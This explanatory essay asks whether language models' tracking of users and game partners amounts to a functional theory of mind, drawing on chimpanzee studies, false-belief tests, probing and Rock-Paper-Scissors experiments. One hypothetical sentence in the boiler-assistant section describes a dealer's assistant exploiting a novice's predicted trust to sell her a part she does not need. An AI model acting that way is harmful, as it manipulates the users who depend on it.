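# Whether AI Systems' Models of Users and Other Agents Amount to a Functional Theory of Mind

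## Theory of mind, language models and the question at issue

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain, predict or influence another agent by way of mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. People use it all day without noticing. Someone who sees a neighbour patting his pockets at a locked door supposes that he wants to get in and believes he brought his keys. The observer can't see this desire or belief, but can infer them from what he is doing and guess that he will look in the car next.

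Psychologists have studied theory of mind in children and other animals since the late 1970s. In recent years they and computer scientists have also looked for it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems talk with people and sometimes play games against people or other AI systems, and their replies depend on some expectation of what the other party means or will do next. Researchers disagree about whether such expectations amount to a theory of mind, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because they use the term differently. A "functional" theory of mind can mean adapting one's behavior to a particular partner, or having internal states that serve the same function as a person's attributions of mental states.

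### The chimpanzee question

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called such a system of inferences a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferring them helps predict behaviour. They deliberately asked only whether the chimpanzee made such inferences, leaving for later whether the inferences were accurate or complete.

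Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests and commercial television. She watched short videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each tape, gave her two photographs, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box when the bananas hung from the ceiling. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to lift cement blocks off a box before he could move it.

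Premack and Woodruff's preferred explanation was that Sarah took the man to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They also took rival explanations seriously, and similar ones have reappeared in the debate over language models. Sarah might have matched objects in the photograph to objects on the screen, which the experimenters prevented by putting every object into every scene. She might have recognised a familiar sequence and supplied its missing last step without considering what the man wanted, a possibility Premack and Woodruff conceded their first experiment could not exclude. Or she might have chosen what she herself would do in the cage. To test that idea, they filmed two actors: Keith, her favourite trainer, and "Bill", for whom she had shown no affection. Offered a photograph of success and one of failure or mishap, Sarah chose success eight times out of eight for Keith and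 twice out of eight for Bill. If she had merely put herself in the actor's place, she would have had no reason to treat the two men differently.

They also wanted to know if Sarah would expect different things of agents who know different things. They imagined showing her an adult and a young child, each facing an unlit heater. If she attributed knowledge as well as purpose, she should expect the child to make more mistakes, such as holding the match in the wrong place. They added that her choice would be of little interest if she had already watched adults succeed and children fail at that task, since she could simply be matching pictures to what she had seen. In the version they ran, a woman and a four-year-old girl attempted six other tasks. The results were inconclusive because Sarah chose the correct outcome five times out of six for each, and the experimenters recalled afterwards that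 children of about that age can do all six.

More than two decades later, Call (2001) found that researchers still disagreed about chimpanzees. Some thought the animals attribute mental states, while others thought they learn which cues matter in which situations. Call did not fully agree with either side, and suggested that chimpanzees do learn cues but can also abstract knowledge from them and apply it to new problems.

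### Sally and the marble

Part of the difficulty is that beliefs are usually true. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, give the example of a piece of chocolate in a basket. An observer who knows where the chocolate is and sees somebody searching for food will expect that person to look in the basket. The observer can predict this from the chocolate's location alone, without considering what the searcher believes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the 1978 paper therefore proposed cases in which the other agent has a false belief, so that a prediction based on the facts differs from one based on the belief.

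Dennett took his example from a Punch and Judy show. *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations* (Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett, 2016) recounts the scene. Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside, and the children in the audience, who saw her slip out, squeal with delight at what is coming. Dennett hoped for a test as natural as that, ideally one without words, but the psychologists who took up the idea mostly designed interviews. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first in 1983, and a simpler version from 1985 became the standard.

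In that version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne hides the marble in a box. The question is where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The child watching knows that the marble is in the box, but Sally did not see the move, so she should still believe it is in the basket and look there. According to Leslie (1994), by about the age of four children get this right by attributing the false belief to Sally and predicting her behaviour from it. Younger children tend to fail.

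A child's failure on the Sally test is hard to interpret. Bloom and German point out that the child must follow two characters, remember both hiding places and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a similar task that doesn't involve belief, in which an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows. And children too young to pass the Sally test already act on what other people know. In a 1996 experiment by Daniela O'Neill, which Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds saw an attractive toy put on a high shelf. When they later asked a parent to fetch it, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture to its place if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there.

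Moll and colleagues used a setup similar to Dennett's puppet show and coded the faces of two-and-a-half-year-olds for signs of tension, such as a bitten lip. In their second experiment, 11 of 16 children showed more tension when a puppet approached a box with a false belief about its contents than when its belief was true. Their first experiment had found no such difference, possibly because the puppet's toy had been the target of a malicious trick and the children felt sorry for the puppet whether its belief was true or false. Even a clean result of this kind can be explained in more than one way. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants’ to children's appreciation of belief*, accept that infants are sensitive to false beliefs but attribute this to unconscious knowledge of regularities in social life. A child who has learned that people search where they last saw a thing will expect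 Sally to look in the basket, whether or not the child has any notion of belief.

### How a language model comes to answer people

A language model begins as a program for continuing text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers, and a stack of processing layers revises these numbers based on the tokens before it, so "bat" may lose its link with animals if "baseball" appeared earlier. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. In training, an automatic procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's billions of parameters to make that token more likely. Developers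 repeat this over enormous quantities of text, most of it from the internet, in a stage called pretraining.

The training objective does not refer to minds, but people wrote the text, much of it is about people, and people act on their beliefs. Suppose a story breaks off at "Sally came back for her marble and went straight to the". If Anne has moved the marble from the basket to the box without Sally seeing, "basket" is a better guess than "box", and a model that favours "basket" makes a smaller error. Training rewards the right word however the model arrives at it. The model might reproduce a Sally story it has met before, apply a regularity about where people search, or keep some record of what Sally has and has not seen. Keller and Eisenmann object to the common inference that a simple training objective implies simple processing inside the model, because evolution's objectives of survival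 and reproduction are also simple, yet they led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. This analogy rebuts a bad argument against a theory of mind in language models but is not evidence that they have one. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, matched humans on published false-belief tests, but it had probably met those tests in training, so test scores do not quickly settle the matter either.

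A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant in a second stage, called post-training. They first train it on examples of instructions and good responses. Human raters then judge its outputs, and reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. Developers also train many recent models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. To make an agent, they connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a program editor and let it act in steps, adding the result of each action to the text it works from. Post-training matters here because it changes what counts as a good output. In pretraining, the output should match what the author wrote next, but once raters are involved it should suit a reader, so any information about who that reader is can help the model.

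Researchers can look for such information inside the model. The numbers that its layers compute for a given input are called activations. Researchers can record all of them, whereas a single measurement in a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from the activations. The researcher runs the model on many inputs whose labels are known, records the activations, fits the classifier to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study in which Lennart Bürger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probe was 94% accurate using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta.

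A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, but the model itself may not use it. Researchers therefore also use steering, which means altering the activations while the model is running, for instance by shifting them in the direction that a probe associates with "false". They then check whether the output changes as predicted. If it does, the altered state probably contributes to the behaviour, although an imprecise change can also disturb much else in the model.

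### One assistant, two users

Suppose two people write to the same assistant about a boiler whose pilot flame has gone out. One says "the little flame" has disappeared and asks what to do. The other reports a low reading from the thermocouple, the sensor that detects the flame, and asks whether to replace it before the gas valve. The assistant answers the novice in plain words, with a warning about gas and advice to call an engineer, and gives the expert two technical sentences. This is close to Premack and Woodruff's heater problem, with the assistant in Sarah's place, and the difference between the replies is compatible with several accounts of how the assistant produced them.

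The question is whether the assistant attributes mental states to its users or merely predicts their behavior. It may have learned that messages containing "thermocouple" go with technical answers, and that people who write "the little flame" tend to ask a certain kind of follow-up question. Neither regularity involves anything that a user knows or believes. The difference is clearer when a user has a false belief. Suppose the novice writes that she has shut off the gas and is about to unscrew the supply pipe, and adds that the handle on the tap lies in line with the pipe, which normally means that the tap is open. The assistant could warn her based on the open tap alone. To predict that she will go ahead calmly, and to explain why, it needs to represent her belief that the gas is off separately from the fact that it is on.

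It also matters how the assistant uses its predictions. It may answer a novice in plain words only because such answers followed similar questions in training, without a prediction of her reaction influencing the reply. The use is strategic if the expected reaction helps to select the reply, as when the assistant puts the warning first because she is likely to pick up the spanner after reading one line. An assistant deployed by a parts dealer might use the same kind of prediction to recommend a valve that the novice does not need, because she is unlikely to check.

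If the assistant does choose its words for their effect on her, does it intend that effect? Philosophers differ on what an intention requires, but most would expect a commitment that guides further reasoning and action. It would therefore be relevant to see whether, when she ignores the warning, the assistant tries another way of stopping her or just answers her next message as it comes.

These questions do not depend on whether the assistant is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be it. Prediction, attribution and strategic use concern what a system's internal states do and how they affect its behaviour, which researchers can investigate with behavioural tests, probes and steering. Accounts differ on whether intention requires consciousness. Otherwise, tracking others' beliefs accurately neither requires consciousness nor follows from it. A program could in principle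 keep accurate track of what each user believes and feel nothing, and a three-year-old who wrongly predicts where Sally will look is plainly conscious.

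## What "functional theory of mind" means

A system can have a functional theory of mind in one of the two senses mentioned earlier and lack it in the other. The adaptive sense requires the system to adjust its actions well to each partner. The causal-role sense requires some of its internal states to play the causal role that attributing beliefs and desires to others plays in a person. The boiler assistant meets the adaptive standard if the novice and the expert each get the reply that serves them best. It meets the causal-role standard only if one of its internal states represents the novice's belief that the gas is off and helps to produce the reply.

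### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) introduced the adaptive sense and argued that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken". Most of these tests, like the Sally test, ask questions about a story and score the answers. This is reasonable for people, because someone who can say what an opponent is about to do will normally act on it too. Riemer and colleagues argue that we shouldn't assume the same of a language model, because its answer to one question may have little to do with the computation behind its next answer. They therefore define two abilities and measure them separately.

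Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what other agents will do. Let $\pi^{-i}$ be the other agents' policy, meaning the rule by which they choose their actions, and let $\hat{\pi}^{-i}$ be the system's model of that policy. Over $T$ steps from a starting state $s_1$, the literal loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Literal}}(s_1, \hat{\pi}^{-i}, \pi^{-i}, T) = \mathbb{D}\big(\phi(a_1^{-i}, \dots, a_T^{-i}),\ \phi(\hat{a}_1^{-i}, \dots, \hat{a}_T^{-i})\big)$$

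Here the $a$ terms are the actions the others take, the $\hat{a}$ terms are the predicted actions, and $\mathbb{D}$ measures the distance between them. The function $\phi$ can translate actions into something more abstract, which Riemer and colleagues allow to include beliefs, desires and emotions. But in their experiments $\phi$ leaves the actions unchanged and $\mathbb{D}$ is the percentage of wrong predictions, so literal theory of mind there means predicting the partner's next move.

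Functional theory of mind in the adaptive sense is the ability to respond rationally to the partner one actually has. The measure is regret:

$$\Delta_{\text{Functional}}(s_1, \pi^i, \pi^{-i}, T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t^{i*} - r_t^i\right)$$

The term $r_t^i$ is the reward the system earns at step $t$, and $r_t^{i*}$ is what an optimal player would have earned against the same partner. The formula does not include predictions, so a system with no regret counts as adapting perfectly, however it does so.

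Rock, Paper, Scissors makes this concrete. A win earns one point, a tie earns nothing and a loss costs one point. If the partner plays rock, the best response, meaning the action that earns most against what the partner actually does, is paper. A player who chooses paper has no regret for that round, one who ties with rock has a regret of 1, and one who loses with scissors has a regret of 2. Choosing at random therefore costs an average of 1 point per round. (Choosing at random is also the equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, but a partner who always plays rock is not trying to exploit anybody.)

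The same reasoning applies to a less predictable partner. In *Observer, Not Player* (2025), language models watch games of Rock, Paper, Scissors and infer the players' strategies. One player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against that player, paper earns 0.25 points per round on average, rock earns nothing and scissors loses 0.25. Paper is still the best response, but a player who ignores the bias now gives up far fewer points. A model that only watches can show literal theory of mind, but it never has to choose a response.

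Riemer and colleagues also propose checking whether a game requires adaptation by playing the best response to one partner against another partner from the same pool and measuring the regret. In Rock, Paper, Scissors with partners who each stick to one move, the regret is 1 point per round, as bad as random play. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma too, in which each player either cooperates or defects, but with one-move partners it fails their check. Under their payoffs, defecting earns 10 points instead of 8 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 0 against a defector. A player can therefore defect every time without knowing whom it faces and have no regret, so Rock, Paper, Scissors is the better test.

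### A hundred rounds against the same move

In the main experiment, each partner repeated one randomly chosen move for all 100 rounds. The prompt gave the language model the rules, the payoffs and a written record of every earlier round. The researchers determined the model's own move by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the possible moves as the next piece of text. They obtained its prediction of the partner's move with a separate prompt that ended just before that move. For comparison, they ran a tabular learner, a simple program that keeps its experience in a table.

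The language models included LLAMA-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. Riemer and colleagues later added a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret of an ideal player using the same predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
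| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| LLAMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

LLAMA-2 70B predicted its partner almost perfectly but played about as well as someone choosing at random. The last column shows how much of the loss its wrong predictions could explain. The model was wrong in 3.2% of rounds, and a player who trusts a wrong prediction loses 1 or 2 points, 1.5 on average. Its errors could therefore explain a loss of 0.048 points per round, a twentieth of what it actually lost. Mixtral did better but still lost more than ten times what its prediction errors could explain.

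The high prediction scores call for some caution, however. The prompt was a list of near-identical sentences, each ending a round with the same move by the other player. The model only had to continue the pattern, which is what pretraining rewards. When Riemer and colleagues asked Mixtral for the same prediction as a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When they asked it to reason step by step first, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about what guessing among three moves would give. The description "predicts well but plays badly" therefore fits Mixtral with the original prompt, but much less well with the other two.

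The chat version of LLAMA-2 70B, which was further trained to follow instructions, predicted worse than the base model and seemed to play slightly better, though the difference in play is within the margin of error. Riemer and colleagues find this intuitive, since such training moves a model away from continuing text and towards making decisions.

### When the model already knows the move

Riemer and colleagues tested whether the gap arises because the model does not use its prediction when it chooses a move. They put Mixtral's own prediction into the prompt before asking for its move. Although these predictions were 92% correct, Mixtral still lost 0.643 points per round.

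They then removed prediction from the task by telling LLAMA-3 70B, a later Meta model, its partner's actual next move. The model only had to work out the best reply from the payoffs it was given. It still lost 0.238 points per round in Rock, Paper, Scissors, almost three times as much as the tabular learner, which started without even knowing the rules. In the Battle of the Sexes, players earn points only if they choose the same option, so the model only had to repeat the option it had just read. Its regret of 1.343 implies that it failed to do so in roughly one round in six.

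Some variations of the prompt suggest why the model had trouble. When the prompt also told the model to maximise its points, regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors fell to 0.153. When the researchers then removed the payoffs, it fell to 0.103. But when they kept the payoffs and removed the record of earlier rounds, it rose to 1.275, worse than choosing at random. Riemer and colleagues infer that the model struggled to reason about the payoffs and about long prompts in general. The model may have been repeating whatever had earned points before.

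This is a problem for using regret to measure theory of mind, because regret combines errors about the partner with errors in choosing a reply. A person who knows that an opponent will play rock, but has forgotten what beats rock, will also lose points, but that doesn't show that they can't understand other people. Using regret this way also assumes that the player is trying to score as many points as possible, and the improvement after an explicit instruction to do so suggests that this was not fully true.

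*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the gap between prediction and action. Models may lack the capacity, they may have it but not use it unprompted, or they may represent the other agent in a way that never affects their choice of action. The textbook finds support for the second explanation in a study of GPT-4, which coordinated better with its partner after the researchers had it predict the partner's move first. Riemer and colleagues' result with LLAMA-3 does not fit any of the three well. LLAMA-3 had the correct move in its prompt, so it did not need to have or retrieve any understanding of its partner, yet it still often chose the wrong reply.

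### Good play with poor predictions

The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model shows the reverse pattern. Its regret of 0.074 is about the same as the tabular learner's, yet it predicted only 63.7% of the partner's moves. A player relying on those predictions would have lost 0.544 points per round, so something other than the predictions the researchers extracted must have guided the model's play. Against a partner who never changes, a player can do very well just by repeating any move that wins.

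That strategy fails against a partner who reacts, and the model also failed, at least in part, when Riemer and colleagues paired it with partners that followed a version of tit-for-tat, which responds to the other player's last move. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, this partner always played the move that would have beaten the model's previous one. A player who notices this can win every round, for example by playing scissors after rock, because the partner will play paper. The model lost 0.906 points per round, close to the result of random play, while the tabular learner lost 0.224.

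In the Battle of the Sexes, the partner copied the model's last choice, and the model lost only 0.045 points per round, compared with 0.468 for the tabular learner. But the best strategy against a copier is to keep choosing one's own favourite option, so a player who did that out of stubbornness would do as well as one who understood the partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner also copied, which makes steady cooperation the best policy, and the model did very badly. Its reported regret of 4.789 points per round looks too high, because under the published payoffs even a player who always defects would lose only about 3 points per round, and no other way of playing does much worse. The failure in Rock, Paper, Scissors does not depend on this number.

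Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the paper already showed the gap narrowing in the simplest game. Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model, correctly predicted 94.6% of its partner's moves in Rock, Paper, Scissors and lost only 0.126 points per round when the prompt included its own prediction. In the Battle of the Sexes, it still lost 1.724 points per round even though 95% of its predictions were correct.

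Later research has used more demanding tests. Van Duijn and colleagues describe Decrypto, a 2025 multi-agent word-guessing game in which language models did worse than people and worse than simple programs that compare word meanings. Reasoning models did worse than older models without reasoning training. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) aims to diagnose how language models model their opponents, not just whether they play successfully. Current models may well have no trouble with an opponent who always plays rock, but the adaptive definition would still have a more basic problem, which concerns the player that did well all along.

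### What the tabular learner lacks

The tabular learner predicts and acts in separate ways. To predict, it counts how often the partner has made each move after each kind of previous round, and predicts the most frequent one. To act, it estimates how much each of its own moves earns. The estimates start high, which encourages it to try every move, and fall when a move earns less than estimated. Against constant rock, the learner soon finds that paper earns a point and the other moves don't, and plays paper from then on. It loses about 8 points over 100 rounds, mostly while learning this.

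Nothing in this program represents what the partner believes or wants. The part that chooses moves does not use the part that predicts them, and it would work equally well on a slot machine with three buttons. Yet the program adapted better than almost every language model in the study. So a system can adapt to a partner without attributing mental states to that partner, and the person who has forgotten the rules shows that someone can attribute mental states without adapting.

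Riemer and colleagues would accept the description of the learner but deny that it is an objection. They say they use "theory of mind" as an idiomatic description of behaviour. They think a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, with the method left open. They see no practical difference between a system that models what another agent is thinking and one that predicts the agent perfectly from a variable that merely correlates with its thinking. They add that requiring an explicit model of the other agent would make sense only if such models allowed some kinds of behaviour that are impossible without them. In reinforcement learning, methods with and without a model can express the same range of behaviour.

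This is a good reply for many practical purposes. A student whose AI tutor adjusts to her mistakes has little reason to care how it does so. But the point about expressible behaviour shows only that a system without a model of its partner could in principle behave in any given way, not that it would learn to do so from the same experience. Suppose the rules reverse after fifty rounds, so that scissors now beats rock. The tabular learner keeps playing paper until enough losses have corrected its estimates, while a player who expects rock and has heard the new rules switches to scissors at once.

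Even the player who switches only needs to predict the partner's next move. Attributing a belief to the partner becomes useful if the partner is also trying to win and hasn't heard that the rules changed. A player who understands this can expect the partner to keep choosing moves that would have won under the old rules, and to stop once somebody explains the new ones. Under Riemer and colleagues' adaptive definition, a system gets credit for exploiting this situation, and it gets the same credit if it does so by trial and error. They deliberately leave out the method, which matters if the question is whether an AI system attributes mental states.

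### Having states that play the part

The causal-role sense draws on functionalism, the view that what a state does makes it a mental state of a certain kind. The belief that it is raining typically comes from seeing or hearing rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads people to take an umbrella. According to functionalism, any state with the right relations to evidence, other states and action is that belief, whether it consists of neural activity or numbers in a computer.

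The same approach works for attributing beliefs to someone else. Suppose an observer thinks Sally believes her marble is in the basket. The observer bases this attribution on what Sally saw, and keeps it when Anne moves the marble behind Sally's back. The observer combines it with the assumption that Sally wants the marble to predict where she will look, and revises it if somebody tells her about the move. The observer can also use it to explain her search afterwards, or to decide whether to warn her. A system has a theory of mind in the causal-role sense if it contains states that behave this way.

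The claim that an AI system has a functional theory of mind is more modest than functionalism about consciousness. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss the thesis that any system that performs the right computations is conscious, and note that critics who tie consciousness to living neural tissue reject it. Someone can agree with those critics and still hold that a computer keeps track of what a character in a story believes.

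A harder question is how closely the states must resemble a person's. If only the right answers matter, a list of every Sally-Anne story with its answer would qualify, but if every detail must match, only a human brain would.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that much of the disagreement about language models comes from confusing two questions, which correspond roughly to these extremes. Suppose a person observes somebody's actions $A$ and infers mental states $M$ using a computation $f$, so that $f(A) = M$. A language model given the same information infers $M'$ using $f'$. The first question is whether the model gives the same answers as the person, $M = M'$. The second is whether it uses the same computation, $f = f'$.

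Hu and colleagues use multiplication as a comparison. A program might store a table of number pairs with their products and look up each answer. Every time it failed on a new pair, its developers could add that pair to the table, and its test scores would rise without any change in how it worked. The program is getting better at multiplying if that means giving the right products, but it isn't multiplying at all if that means carrying out the kind of procedure people use. Hu and colleagues warn that something similar can happen when developers keep updating a commercial model with the same examples that researchers showed it failing on.

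They find that saying a model "has" theory of mind can mean three things, each a stronger claim than the last. The weakest is that the model gives the same answers as people, and the next is that it reaches them by the same computation. The strongest adds that this computation works like a theory, in that the model has a general account of how mental states cause actions and applies it in reverse to infer mental states from actions. They read most of the favourable evidence as supporting only the weakest claim and most of the unfavourable evidence as concerning the computation, so both sets of results can be correct.

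Hu and colleagues want future tests to focus on the computation. That is better than counting correct answers, but the causal-role sense does not require a model to match the human computation. A pocket calculator does not multiply the way schoolchildren do, but it still computes the product from the two numbers, even for pairs nobody has entered before. Psychologists also disagree about whether people understand others by applying a theory of how minds work, imagining themselves in the other person's place, or doing both on different occasions. A language model could have states that track Sally's belief and guide its predictions without using any of these methods.

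The lookup table still fails the causal-role standard. An attribution of belief would affect both the answer about where Sally will look and the answer about why she looks there, but the table stores these as unconnected entries, so changing one would not change the other.

### What would count as evidence

To test for the adaptive sense, researchers have to measure how well the system does with partners who behave in different ways, which doesn't require looking inside it. They also have to determine how much of any failure comes from not predicting the partner. Riemer and colleagues' method of giving the model the partner's move in advance is a good way to do this. Comparing the system with a simple learner is also useful, because it shows how much of a success requires no understanding of anyone.

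Correct answers alone are not enough to show that a system has a theory of mind in the causal-role sense. Testing it on unfamiliar cases helps if they keep the underlying principle but change the surface details. Hu and colleagues point to AGENT, a test in which a system may learn from scenes where somebody crosses a pit by a bridge to avoid walking around it, and then must judge scenes where somebody goes through a hole in a barrier. The system should do well if it learned that people try to save effort, but badly if it learned only about bridges and pits.

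Failure in an unfamiliar case is harder to interpret, because the new version may also require other abilities. In one altered false-belief test, a transparent bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Several language models predicted that a character looking at the bag would expect chocolate. They might have failed to track what she could see, or failed to apply what they knew about transparent plastic. People also did worse on such altered versions than on the originals, though not as badly as the models. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect, and adding control questions for the other abilities involved. The same advice applies to Riemer and colleagues' games, where players also had to handle the payoffs and a long record of earlier rounds.

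A model's answers can't fully establish what produced them, so the causal-role sense also requires evidence from inside the model. Researchers would need to use probes to find an internal state that tracks another agent's belief even when that belief is false, and use steering to show that the model's answers depend on that state. Researchers have done some experiments of this kind with questions about stories.

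Van Duijn and colleagues think the decisive experiment would intervene on such a state while a model is playing a game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and depend on one another's hints. The researchers would alter the model's representation of what its partner believes, rather than ask the model about that belief, and watch what it does next. If the model then gave the hint that suits the altered belief, the representation would be guiding its play the way an attribution of belief guides a person's. As far as van Duijn and colleagues knew in 2026, nobody had done this.

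## Why hard-to-predict agents reward a model of hidden states

A system that has to predict other agents will often do better if it tracks what they know and want. This gives us reason to expect causal-role states in language models even before examining their internals. Researchers first used a similar argument to explain why apes are so intelligent.

### Clever apes with easy lives

In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) observed that apes solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory, yet he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full reasoning powers on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with probes, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying older animals, which takes much less intelligence than inventing it. Evolution tends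 to remove abilities that an animal doesn't need, so something other than practical problems must have made this intelligence worth having.

Humphrey thought primates evolved their intelligence to deal with other members of their group. The idea came to him while watching a colleague's monkeys in a bare cage. They had no objects to explore, but an infant was pestering its mother, and a female was trying to sidle up to a male who was grooming another. An animal in such a group gains from keeping the group together and from outmanoeuvring its companions, so it has to work out what they will do. Predicting them is harder than finding food because they respond to what it does. Humphrey compares the problem to chess, where each move allows several replies and a player has to plan for all of them. If the cleverer animals leave more offspring, the next generation faces cleverer rivals.

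Researchers now call this the social intelligence hypothesis. It predicts that species with more complex societies are more intelligent. Humphrey himself named two possible exceptions: wolves, which may be less intelligent than their complex societies would suggest, and orang-utans, which are intelligent but may not have a complex society. He admitted that such exceptions were easy to explain away because there was no agreed measure of social complexity or intelligence.

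Humphrey also does not show that his animals need a theory of mind. They must calculate what others are likely to do, but they might do so without attributing beliefs, by relying on learned cues, as some researchers thought chimpanzees do.

### Predicting text and predicting its writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the corresponding argument for language models. He describes writing in three steps. A writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and produces an utterance $U$:

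$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

A language model trains only on utterances, but the beginning of a text contains evidence about the writer's beliefs ($B$), desires ($D$) and intentions ($I$), which helps predict the rest. If a text starts by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a good continuation depends on what else a person who believes this would say, even though hardly any other text supports that belief.

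Andreas claims that existing models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's writer and of the people the text mentions. Andreas also claims that these representations affect the continuation the way a writer's mental state affects the writer's words. Together, the claims come close to the causal-role standard.

He illustrated them with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles of ten propositions each. A third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed both. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the articles without telling it who wrote which. A probe reading the network's activations at the fifth token then identified the type of author with 98% accuracy, which may be the best possible. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and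 don't overlap, an author who believes both will draw the first five propositions from a single set in about one of every 16 articles. Nothing in those five propositions distinguishes this author from one who believes only that set, so even the best possible guesser would be wrong about 2% of the time.

When Andreas steered the network by starting it from the average activations for articles of the first type, it produced articles of that type 89% of the time. The network can only continue a text as one author or another would. As he points out, the network as a whole has neither set of beliefs, since its articles contradict one another.

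The experiment shows that predicting text can lead a network to infer a hidden variable and use it. But the variable is a belief only because Andreas designed the authors to have beliefs. A network trained on a mixture of recipes and football reports would presumably also learn to tell them apart, and nobody would describe that as attributing beliefs to the writers.

Andreas's examples from real text leave similar room for doubt. In a 2017 study, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single unit that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas treats the unit as representing what the reviewer intends to express, but it could equally represent the tone of the text. He acknowledges that such experiments find only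 narrow parts of beliefs, desires and intentions that are useful for specific tasks, and no general-purpose representation of them.

### What a searcher's belief is worth

We can calculate how much a predictor gains by tracking a belief. Suppose that in each of 1,000 stories, one person puts an object away, another moves it, and the first comes back to look for it. In 800 stories the searcher saw the move and looks in the new place. In the other 200 the searcher did not see it and looks in the old place. The word that depends on whether the searcher saw the move is the name of the place. Training penalises a predictor by $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct word, so the penalty is zero if the predictor was certain of the correct word and one bit if it gave that word a probability of 50%.

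A predictor that ignores what the searcher saw can do no better than give 80% to the new place and 20% to the old one every time. Its average cost per story is

$$-0.8 \log_2 0.8 - 0.2 \log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

or 722 bits for all 1,000 stories. A predictor that tracks what the searcher saw pays almost nothing. The worst of the three is a predictor that assumes everybody knows where the object is. If it always gives 99% to the new place, it pays 6.6 bits in each of the 200 stories where the searcher is mistaken, and 1.34 bits per story on average.

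A searcher who chooses between the two places by tossing a fair coin is harder to predict than the others, but modelling the searcher's mind doesn't help. Any predictor's loss averages at least one bit per prediction. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a predictor can learn the bias by counting and reduce its average loss to 0.88 bits. Humphrey describes a gambler who keeps betting on red because he has already lost on it repeatedly, as if the roulette wheel would eventually give in, but the wheel has no hidden state of the kind he is modelling.

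When an agent's behaviour is hard to predict, modelling its hidden states helps only if those states influence the behaviour and leave some evidence. For example, if a story never indicates whether the searcher saw the object being moved, the predictor cannot infer where the searcher thinks it is.

Pretraining rewards a language model for inferring what people believe, but it does not include the contest that Humphrey thought had driven intelligence upwards. An ape can notice that a rival has anticipated its move and do something else, whereas a story in the training data stays the same whatever the model predicts.

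### The same gain from a simpler cue

If the searchers who missed the move were exactly those who had left the room, a predictor could learn that people who leave the room look in the old place. It would save the same 722 bits as a predictor that represents what the searcher believes.

Tracking what the searcher saw and tracking where the searcher was give different predictions only in less typical stories. Suppose searchers leave the room in 205 of the 1,000 stories, and five of them watch the move through a window. A predictor that relies on whether the searcher left now has to allow for exceptions, which adds about 34 bits to its total over all the stories. It still saves 688 of the 722 bits. Only the last 5% of the saving depends on tracking what the searcher saw, and a second rule about windows could provide even that. More varied stories would increase this share, but we cannot tell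 from training pressure alone whether a model represents mental states or has a large collection of behaviour rules.

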